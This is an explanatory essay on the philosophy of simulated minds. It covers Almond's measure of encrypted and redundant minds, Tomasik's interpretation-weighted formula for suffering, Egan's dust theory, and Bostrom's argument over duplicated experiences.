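If she always says 50%, she ignores the encryption. Almond thinks this would be right only if the two situations were exactly the same, which never happens in practice because one mind is always slightly harder to find than the other. If she says 50% up to some step and 0% after it, she has to explain what was special about that step. If her answer gradually falls, she is treating both minds as real and giving them different weights, which Almond says amounts to agreeing with him. Suppose each step halves the measure of the blue simulation. After n steps, the probability of blue is 1/(1 + 2^n),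 which is 1/3 after one step and 1/1,025 after ten.

This argument is less conclusive than it looks, because ignorance can also make a probability fall. Suppose the person believes in a sharp cut-off and thinks it is equally likely to lie at any of the first hundred steps. After fifty steps, she would give the blue simulation an even chance of still containing anybody. If it does, she has an even chance of being in it, so the simplest way of combining the two gives her a 25% probability of blue. This probability falls smoothly to zero over the hundred steps, even though she thinks every mind either exists or doesn't.

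Almond can reply that she is uncertain about a fact that nothing in the world seems to settle. That is a good reply, but it repeats the complaint about arbitrary cut-offs that he made about the 10^21 bits. The example of the balls explains what a partial mind could be, namely a mind that you should less strongly expect to be, but it adds little to the case that such minds exist.

### Combining computers

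Almond told SilasBarta that his main argument concerned what happens to probabilities when we combine computers, and had never been about Searle's wall. In his first article, he asks how likely a simulated person is to be in each of three computers, A, B and C. He concludes that the more redundancy an implementation has, the more likely it is to be the one causing her experiences.

To see why he might want this, suppose A and B run the red simulation and C runs the blue one. If every computer counts equally, the probability of red is two-thirds. An engineer then joins A to B, wire by wire, until each pair of matching switches works as a single thick switch. The joined machine computes exactly what A and B computed. If it counts as one computer, the probability of red has dropped to a half, and adding one of the wires must have caused the drop. If redundancy counts, the probability can stay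 at two-thirds throughout. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has examined this kind of duplicated hardware in more detail.

On this view, neurons and chips have no special status, but the way an engineer builds a machine affects how strongly a person should expect to be in it. This is a weak form of substrate dependence, though even that would surprise some computationalists.

The commenter loqi, who had objected that minds have no location, thought Almond had the effect of redundancy backwards. Loqi argued that more redundancy only means that a person who can explore her surroundings will find more encodings of herself there. Until the draw, her experiences are the same in both simulations, so loqi would identify with both and anticipate seeing both balls. Almond answered that we should imagine the copying has already happened, and that the person knows she is one of the software versions but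 doesn't know which.

Almond gave two more cases. In one, a person learns that a billion identical machines are running her and that somebody will soon switch off 90% of them. In the other, a visitor from outside is about to log in to some of the machines, and she wonders whether she will meet him. Almond thinks it could matter to her in both cases which machine she is on. For loqi, switching off the machines only leaves fewer encodings of her to find, and the visitor both will and won't appear.

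Neither Almond nor loqi gives the other much reason to change position. If a person can be in two places until her experiences diverge, Almond's probabilities don't refer to anything before then. But loqi admitted having no good answer to what a person should expect with a billion red simulations and one blue, which is the sort of question people would ask if they ever became software.

### Counting the ways to find a mind

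Almond's idea is that a mind's measure depends on the share of possible finding algorithms that find it. This also covers redundancy, since there are more ways to find a redundant mind. "More ways for who to find you?" loqi asked. An observer too far from the wall for its light to reach her couldn't learn about it with any algorithm, and a mind might encrypt itself but give a few friends the key. It seemed to loqi that Almond had to define his measure relative to a set of observers.

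Almond didn't answer this directly, but his definition suggests what he would say. He counts all the algorithms that anybody could apply in principle, so nobody has to own or run them. He also says we should think of the numbers as a density, not as absolute.

This doesn't completely answer loqi, because the mind's measure still depends on what we count as the system. A finder is a program that takes a complete description of a physical system and outputs the history of a mind. Suppose the encrypted mind's key has 128 bits and a friend has written it in a notebook in the same room as the computer. If the system is just the computer, a finder has to contain the key, but if it is the whole room, a finder can read the key from the notebook and only has to specify where the notebook is, which might take far fewer than 128 bits. The mind therefore has more measure in the room than in the computer.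 Almond said in steven0461's thread that it is hard to say where a program starts and ends, because we could validly treat the room around a computer as part of the simulation. Without a rule for drawing the boundary, there is no single answer to how much of the mind exists.

The idea of a share also needs to be made more precise. There are infinitely many possible programs, so they can't all have equal shares. If each had the same weight, the total would be infinite if that weight were positive and zero if it were zero. Almond's talk of density suggests tracking the proportion of finders in a longer and longer list of programs, but the answer can depend on the order of the list. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if we list them in the usual order. If we list two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every number still appears, but only about a third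 of any long stretch is even.

Ordering programs by length gives a sensible result if the reference machine reads a program from left to right and ignores any bits after its end. Suppose a 60-bit program is a finder. Of the 2^100 strings of 100 bits, 2^40 begin with that program, so its share is 2^−60. Its share of the 1,000-bit strings is the same. Adding up the shares of all the finders gives the sum of 2^−L from the universal distribution, except that the programs are also given the description of the system. So we can rescue Almond's proportion, but only by counting shorter finders for more and choosing a machine. Almond looked for a programming language free of bias towards particular uses, which would help with the choice of machine.

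The sum also accounts for redundancy. If a second identical computer provides a second 60-bit finder, the total doubles from 2^−60 to 2^−59. The weight 2^−K would not change, because it depends only on the length of the shortest finder.

### Programs that ignore the system

As with the gas, a finder can ignore the system and generate the mind's whole history from scratch. Every system therefore gives the mind at least as much measure as the finders that ignore the system do.

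Suppose a mind's shortest program has 1,000 bits, which is far too few for a person but keeps the numbers manageable. A 60-bit finder can extract the mind from a computer that runs it. Extracting it from a wall takes a finder of at least about 1,000 bits, because nothing in the wall makes the job easier. If we count only the shortest finder in each case, the mind gets a weight of 2^−60 from the computer and 2^−1000 from the wall. The first weight is 2^940 times the second, or about 9 × 10^282 times.

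That is enough to make the walls negligible. Even if each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe counted as a separate wall, their combined weight would be only about 10^−203 of the computer's. It's also unclear whether we should add their weights, since the same program does the computing each time and the atoms contribute nothing.

The floor also limits how far encryption can reduce the mind's measure. Almond is right that the hiding has no end, in the sense that the software can always add another layer. But if each layer has its own 128-bit key, and we ignore the short decryption routine, a finder that contains the keys grows from 60 bits to 188, then 316, and passes 1,000 at the eighth layer. From then on, the program that ignores the computer is shorter, so more encryption does not reduce the measure further.

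The measure might stop falling even earlier. A finder could try every possible key and stop when the result looks like the orderly history of a mind. This program contains no keys, so its length hardly depends on how long they are. If it took 300 bits, the measure would never fall much below 2^−300. The search would be hopeless in practice, since even for a single 128-bit key, a machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need almost 800 times the age of the universe to try them all. But Almond's proportion depends on how many algorithms succeed, not on how long they run, so a mind that is very hard to find in practice may not be hard to find in his sense. Penalising slow programs would bring the two senses closer, but we would then need a reason to think that search time affects how much of a mind exists.

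This analysis supports SilasBarta more than the original exchange did. Almond denied that there was anything special about the length at which the finder matches the mind. On the program-length version of his measure, that length is special, because the shortest finder stops growing there and the object stops helping. SilasBarta was also right that a finder with 10^21 + 1 bits is slightly too long, because there is always one of about 10^21 bits that ignores the object. But Almond was right that nothing sudden happens on the way there, since each extra bit halves the weight until the shortest finder stops growing.

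SilasBarta's mutual information appears in the arithmetic. In its program-length form, the mutual information between an object and a mind is the number of bits the object saves, meaning the length of the shortest program without the object minus the length with it. The computer saves 940 bits and the wall saves practically none, so the ratio of 2^940 is 2 raised to the power of the computer's mutual information with the mind. The two proposals rank these objects in the same order but differ over how fast the weight should fall. A second computer that saves 900 bits has about 96% as much mutual information with the mind as the first, but only about a trillionth of the weight on Almond's measure.

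The two proposals also share a weakness. A disk that holds a complete log of the simulation has at least as much information about the mind as the computer that produced the log, and it might need an even shorter finder. So both proposals, as stated in 2009, imply that the disk, even when idle, contains the mind at least as much as the running computer does. Klein's reply to Maudlin, that computing depends on what the material actually does, would exclude the disk. An account that only counts finders needs a further condition, such as Chalmers's requirement of reliable transitions, or must at least give such transitions some weight.

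### Universal realizability and Egan's dust

Almond accepts universal realizability, and says this frees him from worrying about consistency while measure keeps things statistically predictable. He goes further than Putnam or Searle, since he thinks we could apply any interpretation we liked to a single electron in the wall and obtain any algorithm. Tomasik, who quotes this on Reducing Suffering, isn't sure he agrees, because the usual definition requires a separate physical state for each state of the computation, and an electron may not have enough. In the floor calculation, though, it makes little difference whether we start from a wall or an electron, because the finder uses neither.

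In the thread, loqi asked how this compared with the dust hypothesis from *Permutation City*, Greg Egan's 1994 novel. According to this hypothesis, the pieces of reality can fit together in many ways to make different universes, all equally real. The novel's main character, Paul Durham, makes a software copy of himself and computes its states out of order. Egan explains in *The Dust Theory*, an FAQ he first posted in 2007, that he wanted to dramatise the idea that how a mind's states are arranged in time or space makes no difference to its experience. He admits that a computer almost certainly could not skip ahead as the novel describes. A workable version would compute some of the states in an encoding so obscure that an uninformed observer might not make sense of it in a million years.

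That is very close to Almond's encrypted mind. Egan points out that the experiments prove nothing, because the copy's initial state completely determines its final mental state, whichever encoding the computer uses in between. Likewise, if Almond's mind decrypted itself and reported that it had felt fine throughout, it would have made the same report whether or not anything had happened to its experience. Almond's case is therefore a test of how coherent theories of mind are, and running the software could not settle it.

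The two views differ over how much has to exist at the start. Egan's hypothesis needs a universe to supply the dust. Almond thinks that if interpretations produce real objects, they can do so from very little data or none. An algorithm that takes no input still describes something, and he would count this as an abstraction of nothing, which exists as much as anything else does. Further interpretations of that object would produce further objects. The program that set the floor already outputs a mind while ignoring the wall, and Almond is willing to remove the wall altogether. He says his argument has to apply to everything, because a rule that covered only minds would be an odd kind of dualism.

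That is a lot to accept just to avoid a cut-off. It also makes the debate's original question, whether a wall contains a mind, seem less important. If a mind exists without any physical system, that question can only be about how much the wall adds, and on the figures above the wall adds nothing.

Egan doesn't take the dust hypothesis very seriously, although he says he has never heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Some readers object that a sequence of states is conscious only if the earlier states cause the later ones. Egan answers that, under the hypothesis, causality is only correlation between states. Chalmers would reject this, since his test depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Egan doubts the hypothesis because the universe we observe follows far simpler and more uniform laws than lasting observers require. If every arrangement of the dust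 with such observers were real, he expects that chaotic surroundings would outnumber orderly ones by billions to one, so we should be very surprised to find ourselves in orderly ones.

This objection is serious for a view that counts every arrangement equally. Almond could reply that his measure gives less weight to arrangements that are hard to find. A commenter under *Getting over dust theory*, a LessWrong post about Egan's doubts, similarly suggested that lawful simulations might have a higher density of observers. The program-length version of the measure allows a rough check. There are 2^n ways to add n bits of random disorder to an orderly world, but describing any one of them takes about n extra bits, which divides its weight by about 2^n. All the disordered worlds together then weigh about as much as the orderly one. This removes Egan's billions-to-one odds, but a person who relied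 on this reasoning would still have to take seriously the possibility that her surroundings were about to stop making sense.

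## Tomasik's weighted sum over all interpretations

Almond used measure mainly to ask how strongly a person should expect to be in one simulation rather than another. Tomasik wants to reduce suffering, so he needs to know how much of it there is in any system, such as a brain, an insect or a computer. His essay *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, on the website Reducing Suffering, offers a formula that uses every interpretation of a system at once. Almond's general approach inspired it, but Tomasik says he read the details of Almond's paper only after writing most of the essay.

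### The formula

Let p be a physical system and i an interpretation of it. Applying i to p gives a computation, c(p,i). V(c) is the moral value of that computation, which is negative if the computation amounts to suffering, and w(p,i,c) is the weight of the interpretation. For any one system, the weights of all the interpretations sum to one. Then:

value of p = the sum, over all interpretations i, of V(c(p,i)) × w(p,i,c(p,i))

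Because the weights sum to one, this is a weighted average of the values that the different interpretations find.

V comes from human judgement. Tomasik imagines a "sentience classifier", a program that takes a description of a physical system and returns a list of emotions and a score. Someone might train it on examples, rating a minute of drowning at −50 and a minute of burning alive at −400, and then revise the ratings if its scores differed from them for a good reason. They could also start from general principles about how much reward learning or self-reflection matters. To find out which emotions a system has, they would replace V with a score for how far a computation embodies an emotion such as fear or joy.

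### What goes into the weight

The first factor is simplicity, with a weight proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies the interpretation. The weight depends on the complexity of the interpretation, not the complexity of the computation, so interpreting a desktop computer as running a program with millions of lines can still get a high weight.

Tomasik takes reliability and counterfactual robustness from Chalmers, but uses them only to raise or lower an interpretation's weight. He illustrates robustness with a program: if the wind is blowing in London, Santa Claus visits New York, and otherwise the Earth orbits the sun. On a still day the Earth does orbit the sun, so the world has carried out one branch correctly. The interpretation still gets a low weight, because Santa would not have come if the wind had been blowing. If he would have come, the interpretation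 would get a higher weight, even though the events of that still day would be the same.

So two events can be physically identical and still differ in value because of something that didn't happen. Tomasik shares Bishop's worry, which is why he doesn't require robustness. But making robustness a matter of degree only shrinks the problem, because deleting a branch that never runs would still slightly change the value of the run.

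These two factors do help with the idle disk that holds a log of a simulation. No record on the disk causes the next, so the interpretation would lose most of its weight. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik raises a similar doubt about the digits of pi, which presumably encode every brain somewhere. Even if somebody wrote out enough digits, the encoded brains would not change over time, and he finds it unclear how much a snapshot of a brain matters.

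Another possible factor is how natural a representation is. Putting one atom next to another implements 1 + 1 = 2 fairly directly. A machine that turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010 might be doing the same sum, but if we read the digits from right to left, it turns 8 and 8 into 4. If we swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it turns 14 and 14 into 13.

Substrate could affect the weight directly here. Neurons represent some magnitudes by how fast they fire, which seems more natural than a string of binary digits, so a brain might get slightly more weight than a digital computer doing the same thing. Tomasik doubts that this adds much, because the simplicity factor should already count the extra complexity of binary, and natural quantities can be ambiguous too. For example, some researchers think that bursts of dopamine signal a better reward than expected and bursts of serotonin a worse one, but their roles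 could just as easily have been reversed.

Substrate can matter more when finer details count, as in Chalmers's test. If every molecule counts, only biological neurons qualify, whereas a giant lookup table is enough if only inputs and outputs count. Tomasik therefore regards functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does, as a range of theories. He thinks someone who says a digital copy of her brain wouldn't fully be her is right in a sense, because the copy leaves out some of her brain's processes, and that it is up to her which processes count.

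There are also fewer sensible ways to interpret a long program. Suppose a system looks like a learning agent. It takes an action three times, receives the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111, and keeps taking it. The next three times it receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and after that it avoids the action. In two's complement, a common way of writing negative numbers in binary, the rewards were 3, 6 and 7, followed by −1, −5 and −8, which fits the agent's behaviour. If the numbers are all positive, the later rewards were 15, 11 and 8, and the agent gave up the action after its three largest rewards.

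Tomasik says the all-positive interpretation is possible but more complex. The extra complexity must come from explaining why an agent would avoid rewards, since the rule for decoding the digits as positive numbers is at least as short. So K has to cover both the numbers and the labels we attach to them, such as "reward".

He reasons the same way about a video-game character that runs away when shot. Its code makes it run and lowers its reward when it gets hurt. It has no code for thoughts about savouring bullets, which would support the interpretation that it loves bullets and runs away to space them out.

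### Three interpretations of one agent

We can assign invented numbers to three interpretations of the learning agent just after its last bad reward. In the first, rewards can be negative and the agent is suffering. In the second, all rewards are positive and the agent is enjoying itself. The third maps the computer's molecules, one by one, to an ecstatic human being. This mapping would need a vast number of bits, but we use 30 here. Tomasik doesn't say how to combine the factors, so we multiply them for each interpretation and divide each product by the sum of the products.

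| Interpretation | Length | Simplicity, relative to the first | Reliability and robustness | Final weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering agent | 10 bits | 1 | 1 | 0.889 | −40 | −35.6 |
| Happy agent | 13 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0.111 | +40 | +4.4 |
| Ecstatic human | 30 bits | about 1/1,000,000 | 0.01 | about 8.5 × 10^−9 | +1,000 | +0.0000085 |

The agent's value is about −31.1, so it counts as suffering, though somewhat less than under the best interpretation alone. Tomasik expects the simplest interpretation will usually dominate the sum.

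The ecstatic human adds little to the sum here, but only because V is small. A number like 10^100 has a very short description, so an interpretation with 10^100 ecstatic humans needs to be only a few dozen bits longer than one with a single human. If V adds up the value of each person, that interpretation would outweigh everything else in the table. To prevent this, either V needs an upper limit or the discount for unreliability has to get steeper as the number of humans in the interpretation grows.

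### Simple computations get most of the weight

Tomasik himself raises a different difficulty. Any physical process can be interpreted as a machine that moves from one state to another whatever its input is. We choose a moment and call everything before it the first state and everything after it the second. The process then implements the machine robustly, and hardly any interpretation could be shorter. Strained interpretations are also short when a computation lasts only a few steps, because they have little to specify.

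Suppose this two-state interpretation takes 4 bits. It then has 64 times the weight of the suffering agent, and adding it to the table gives it about 98% of the total weight. If the two-state machine has no value, the agent's value shrinks from −31.1 to about −0.54. If the machine has a value of −1, the total value is about −1.5, nearly two-thirds of it from the machine. A rock in which we can find little else would then score about −1.

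His first response is that V might be small enough for simple computations that they don't dominate the sum. But if finding a person in a brain takes 1,000 bits more than finding the two-state machine, the person must be worth 2^1000 (about 10^301) times as much just to contribute equally. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), he suggests rough ways to estimate degrees of consciousness, such as the length of a program or the number of neurons in a brain. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so estimates of this kind fall far short of the required ratio.

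We could instead set V to exactly zero for simple computations. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Tomasik for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, believes that a system has no consciousness unless certain features work together in the right way. He compares Tomasik's view to telling someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine that she should also have some affection for sea slugs, since they resemble it a little. He calls the result "pan-everythingism about everything".

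Tomasik replies that small resemblances start to matter when somebody wants to maximise a total. An agent that wanted as many tables as possible would have to decide whether an electron is a table to some tiny degree, because there are so many electrons. This seems right about maximisers, but it doesn't show that the degree must be above zero. Letting V be zero, though, brings back the kind of cut-off Almond objected to, because we would have to say which computation is the simplest one that matters and why a slightly simpler one doesn't matter at all. Muehlhauser accepts that consciousness has no sharp boundary, so he would presumably expect V to fall gradually to zero.

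Tomasik's second response is to accept that simple computations dominate. Reducing Suffering's *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics* compares about 10^80 hydrogen atoms in the observable universe with about 10^10 humans. If each atom had 10^−70 times the sentience of a person, the atoms together would have as much as all of humanity. He argues that giving simple physical processes even less weight would only delay the point at which they dominate. Intelligent life might last 10^200 years at most, but random fluctuations in empty space could continue unimaginably longer and would eventually outweigh it unless they counted for nothing. He acknowledges that some physicists doubt these fluctuations happen.

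Tomasik began as a sceptic about suffering in physics and came to embrace the idea, but he doesn't let it dominate his priorities. One split of resources he finds plausible gives 10% to animals that clearly suffer, 25% to insects and similar creatures, 40% to the digital minds of the far future and 25% to the most speculative possibilities, including physics. He uses these percentages, which don't come from the formula, to limit how far any single theory, including his own, can determine what he does.

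He also considers weights that would reward detail. Suppose we pretend that some random computation generated the physical system, and ask which computation it probably was. By Bayes' theorem:

P(c,i | p) ∝ P(p | c,i) × P(c,i)

The last term favours simple computations and interpretations. The term before it favours those that predict the physical system accurately, so the two-state machine does badly, because it predicts almost nothing about where any molecule will be. But the laws of physics do best of all. For example, describing a brain as a mind might take 1,000 bits and leave 10 bits of physical detail unexplained every second, while the laws of physics and the brain's starting state take 5,000 bits and leave nothing unexplained. The mind has more weight at first, but the two are equal after 400 seconds, and after 500 seconds the laws of physics have 2^1000 times as much. As Tomasik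 recognises, this defeats the purpose, since a functionalist wanted to find a mind in the brain and not just particles.

### One system or two

The formula gives the value of a single system but doesn't define what counts as one. Suppose two identical computers each run the suffering agent, and we leave out the two-state machine. If we count them separately, their total weight is two and their total value is −62.2. Their total weight is only one if we count them as a single system. If we also interpret the pair as running the same computation as before, with the same value, the pair scores −31.1, so grouping the computers halves the calculated suffering.

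We can avoid this by requiring an interpretation of the pair to consist of one interpretation for each computer, then multiplying their weights and adding their values. If we ignore the ecstatic human, both agents are suffering with a weight of 0.889 × 0.889, or 0.790, and a value of −80. Both are happy with a weight of 0.012 and a value of +80. In the remaining cases one is suffering and one is happy, so the values cancel. The weighted sum is −62.2, the same as before. This works for any two separate systems because each system's weights sum to one.

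But the repair assumes that an interpretation must cover the whole system. If we also allow interpretations that ignore one of the computers, each of those yields only one agent, and the total moves back towards −31.1. The repair also assumes that running the same computation twice is twice as bad, which people who don't count copies separately would deny.

Dividing by the total causes another problem, because it removes any discount that all of a system's interpretations share. If the agent's computer became so faulty that every interpretation in the table lost nine-tenths of its reliability, the final weights would stay the same and the agent would still score −31.1.

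Giving each system a total weight of one is also a little like weighting every brain equally. Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant* gives the example of Harry, a human with 50 pain signals in his knee and 500 signals of enjoyment, and Sam, a snail with 50 pain signals and 5 of enjoyment. Harry barely notices the pain in his knee, but Sam's pain is overwhelming. This suggests that signals should count relative to the size of the brain they are in. Taken to an extreme, however, the same reasoning applies to a branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instructions will come next. A wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it, but nobody thinks this is as bad as a zebra being eaten alive. Tomasik remains undecided between weighting brains equally and weighting them by size.

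The problem gets worse when systems overlap. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* (Tomasik, 2015) starts from a thought experiment in which the people of China telephone one another in the pattern of a brain's neurons, so that the country forms a collective mind. If we count this mind as well as the citizens, we have to ask whether China minus one unimportant person is a further mind. If we count every subset of the atoms in the observable universe, we get about 2^(10^80) systems. Even if we count only connected regions, a person's body is one system, and her body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of her forehead is another.

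A more promising idea is to look for the smallest systems that fit a template for some kind of experience, which would exclude the air. But there might be an astronomical number of templates. For now, Tomasik picks out the most obvious individuals at each obvious level of organisation and adds them up, which he admits is "pretty hacky".

### What the weights describe

These choices don't worry Tomasik, because he doesn't think the weights measure anything that exists independently of us. In his view there is only physics, and "conscious" is a word we apply to some physical systems when we take what he calls a "phenomenal stance" towards them. Reducing Suffering's *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness* compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table.

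Tomasik also uses tables to answer Putnam and Searle. Any large enough block of matter contains the shape of a table, if we carve it out in our imagination. Nobody concludes from this that being a table has nothing to do with structure. We call some things tables because it is more natural to see them that way. He thinks the same is true of algorithms and minds, and that they seem different from tables only because people assume consciousness is an extra property that a thing either has or lacks.

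On this view, a weight is a "degree of resemblance" between a physical process and what we mean by a certain computation. The weight can reflect how well an interpretation helps us make predictions. Interpreting a dog's brain as thirsty lets us predict that the dog will go to its water bowl, but finding the same thirsty dog in the molecules of a wall doesn't let us predict where any of the molecules will go next. However, we decide how much to care about each degree of resemblance. Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, says that any way of conceptualising consciousness is "a sort of spiritual poetry".

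Tomasik's numbers mean something different from Almond's. For Almond, the suffering agent and the happy agent would both exist, one with eight times the measure of the other. For Tomasik, −31.1 is how much to care about the machine, and there is no further fact about which agent is there. He treats self-locating probability similarly. Suppose one copy of a person runs in a blue room and two run in a red room, and none of them can see. He thinks "I" can refer to all three, so there is no fact about which one she is, but she should still bet on red because then two of the three copies win. She can ignore the copies of her in the walls, since they will stop matching her on the next step unless somebody invents new rules to keep them matching.

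A realist about consciousness thinks there is a fact about whether a system is in pain, whatever anyone decides to care about. Johnson (2017) criticises Tomasik from this position in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*. He imagines shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some interpretations, the popcorn has just simulated somebody being tortured, and under others it hasn't. Johnson says a computationalist can't say clearly whether torture took place, because there is no objective way to derive a computation from a physical system.

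Tomasik's formula gives the torture a negligible weight, but Johnson's complaint then applies to the weights. If two people choose different weights, nothing in the world makes either of them wrong. Johnson mentions that Tomasik thinks many animals suffer, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also holds a computational view of the mind, is confident that they don't. Johnson argues that a theory of consciousness should be able to settle such disagreements, and that we will need one even more for artificial minds that can't tell us how they feel. When he asked Tomasik what makes one definition of consciousness better than another, Tomasik mentioned agreement among our feelings of empathy, principles of non-discrimination and knowledge of cognitive science. Johnson replied that opinions have no reason to converge unless there is a truth for them to converge on.

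That reply is too strong. People can come to agree about what counts as a table, or what is fair, because they have similar concerns and know the same facts. His worry about disagreement is harder to dismiss. With the two-state machine in the table, a small change to V determines whether the agent or the machine contributes most of the value, and Tomasik's view allows either choice. Johnson doesn't reject weights altogether. He agrees with Tomasik that some interpretations are more natural and useful than others, and encourages him to work this out systematically.

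Realists who want to keep computationalism also face difficulties. Percy (2024), in a draft paper on arbitrariness in computational theories of consciousness, argues that each theory he examines comes under pressure to weaken at least one of three claims: that the computation makes a causal difference, that substrate doesn't matter, or that the theory can avoid finding minds almost everywhere. Tomasik willingly gives up the third. But a realist can object that a person's agony doesn't seem to depend on anyone, herself included, deciding how much her brain resembles a mind in pain. Tomasik would answer that the physical process in her brain goes on whatever anyone calls it, and that we decide only what to call it and how much to care about it, but to a realist this leaves out the fact that she feels pain.

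## Bostrom's divided computer

Whether pain in two identical computers is twice as bad as pain in one depends on whether the second computer adds an experience of its own. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that it does. He imagines two brains that are identical atom for atom, each of which would have a certain experience if the other did not exist. Under the thesis he calls Duplication, the brains have two experiences that feel exactly alike, whereas under the opposite thesis, Unification, they share a single experience.

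The question is how many experiences there are, which may differ from the number of people, since one person might have two identical experiences at once and perhaps two people could share a single experience. Bostrom expects some physicalists to dismiss the dispute as verbal, because both sides agree on the physical facts. He replies that the answer affects what we ought to do and what we can learn from evidence, so we can't settle it by convention.

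### Pain and evidence in an infinite universe

If someone copies a brain that is in severe pain, Duplication implies that the copy adds a second severe pain, which is a strong reason not to make it. Unification implies that the copy adds no pain. It also implies that torturing a person would add no pain if another brain were already in the state the torture would produce, which Bostrom finds far-fetched.

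The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks the cosmological data suggest. Random processes have a tiny chance of producing any given human brain state, so in an infinite universe every possible state would almost certainly exist somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification were true, nobody could cause a new pain or pleasure. Universal realizability has the same consequence, because rocks would already implement the computation for every possible experience.

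In *Re: Bostrom Paper*, a post to the Everything List mailing list, Marchal (2008) accepts Duplication on Bostrom's physicalist assumptions but calls this step "wishful thinking". He thinks ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. Marchal is right that an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. A defender of Unification could also say that there is only one pain but that it matters more when more brains have it. That would save ethics, but it would leave little practical difference between the two theses, since additional brains in pain would matter morally under both, whether as more pains or as more weight on one pain.

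Bostrom's argument from evidence concerns the cosmic background radiation, the glow left over from the early universe. Its temperature is about 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 K because their instruments fail or they hallucinate. Suppose one reading in a million is wrong in this way, and that if the true temperature were 3.1 K, one in a million would wrongly be 2.7 K. Under Duplication, a person who reads 2.7 K has evidence favoring 2.7 K over 3.1 K by almost a million to one, because nearly all such readings occur in universes where 2.7 K is the true temperature.

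Under Unification, each possible experience exists exactly once, whichever temperature is correct. There are presumably as many precise ways to experience a reading of 3.1 K as a reading of 2.7 K, so the reading is no evidence for either temperature. Even if there were more ways to experience a reading of 2.7 K, it still wouldn't be evidence, because those experiences would exist whichever temperature was correct.

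A defender of Unification could again give more weight to experiences that more brains have. Bostrom thinks any such repair would be less natural than counting the experiences separately. But in an infinite universe both readings occur infinitely often, so counting gives proportions only if we also choose an order to count in, such as by taking larger and larger regions of space.

He also appeals to intuition. If Unification were true, he says, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it entered states that some other brain had already been in. This is a little unfair to Unification. At 10:34 the brain would still have an experience, but it wouldn't add a new one, just as a second copy of a novel contains the whole story but isn't another novel.

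### Zuboff's exchanged brains

The comparison with novels comes from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, the only writer Bostrom could find who took an explicit position on the question. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines that a mad scientist has put your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other. Electrodes feed both brains the same signals, so both seem to be reading the same page.

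The scientist then exchanges a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, so quickly that the activity in both continues undisturbed. It seems natural to say that you stay where you are, and the same seems true after the second, third and fourth exchanges. But all the material has now changed ends, just as if the scientist had picked up the two brains and swapped them, and in that case we would say that you had moved. Zuboff finds it implausible that the way the material was swapped could make such a difference. He concludes that there was only ever one experience and one subject, at both ends of the table.

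He compares this to two copies of *Huckleberry Finn*. Cutting both down the spine and exchanging their first halves changes the copies but not the novel. If we burn one copy, Huck survives in the other. Zuboff eventually concludes that all conscious beings are the same person.

Bostrom replies that there is one experience for each lump of brain matter at every moment of the exchange. Whether we say that the brains changed places or that they stayed put and exchanged their matter, there are two experiences. This seems to answer the argument. Two ships that exchanged planks one by one would raise the same puzzle, and nobody would conclude that there had been only one ship. Zuboff would say that a subject, unlike a ship, can't be half here and half there. But Bostrom doesn't need to track a subject through the exchange, because he only counts the experiences that exist at each moment.

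Zuboff's second argument is based on probability. If we find a thousand coins on the floor, all showing heads, this favors the theory that they are double-headed over the theory that they are fair by a factor of 2^1000. Likewise, if you could exist only because particular matter came together in a particular pattern, your existence was extremely improbable. On Zuboff's view, any conscious being would have been you, so he takes your existence as evidence for that view.

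He offers another comparison to show that we can reason this way even if we would otherwise have noticed nothing. You wake up because one of your aunts has found *Huckleberry Finn* in a bookshop. One aunt would have accepted any copy in the shop, and the other would have asked only about the copy nearest the phone. Since you are awake, the first aunt probably called. But you exist whichever aunt calls. On the ordinary view of persons, nobody exists beforehand who might or might not be born, so it isn't clear that anyone was lucky.

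### Splitting a copper wire

If duplicating a brain creates a second experience, that experience should appear at some point in the process. To look for that point, Bostrom assumes computationalism and imagines a computer made of copper wires, running a program that simulates both a mind and its surroundings. Two deterministic computers that start this program in the same state will always match each other, whereas random noise at the synapses would soon make two brains diverge.

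An engineer divides the computer in four steps:

1. Electrical signals pass along a wire as the program runs.
2. The engineer imagines a plane running lengthwise through the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. She slides a thin insulating sheet into the plane.
4. She cuts through the insulator and moves the two halves of the wire far apart.

She does the same to every wire, memory register and logic gate. The strength of the current makes no difference to the computation, and she adjusts the power supply so that each new computer has as much current as the old one. By Duplication, there is one experience at step 1 and two after step 4.

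Step 3, when the engineer inserts the sheet, is the remaining candidate for creating an experience, because imagining a plane can't create one and it seems that moving apart two halves that already work separately can't either. Before the sheet is inserted, an obstruction in the top half of a wire would make current flow around it through the bottom half. Afterwards, the halves no longer depend on each other, so giving the top computer a different input would change its computation but not the bottom one's. Bostrom concludes that something like these counterfactual dependencies determines where one mind ends and another begins. He thinks Klein's account, which uses dispositions, gives the same answer.

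This conclusion is strange because no current was crossing the plane, so the sheet blocks nothing and every signal continues as before. By Maudlin's supervenience thesis, an idle object shouldn't be able to add an experience. Anyone who doubted that Olympia's idle copies could switch consciousness on should also doubt that an idle sheet could double it. Klein's account helps somewhat, because the sheet changes how each half of the wire is disposed to behave.

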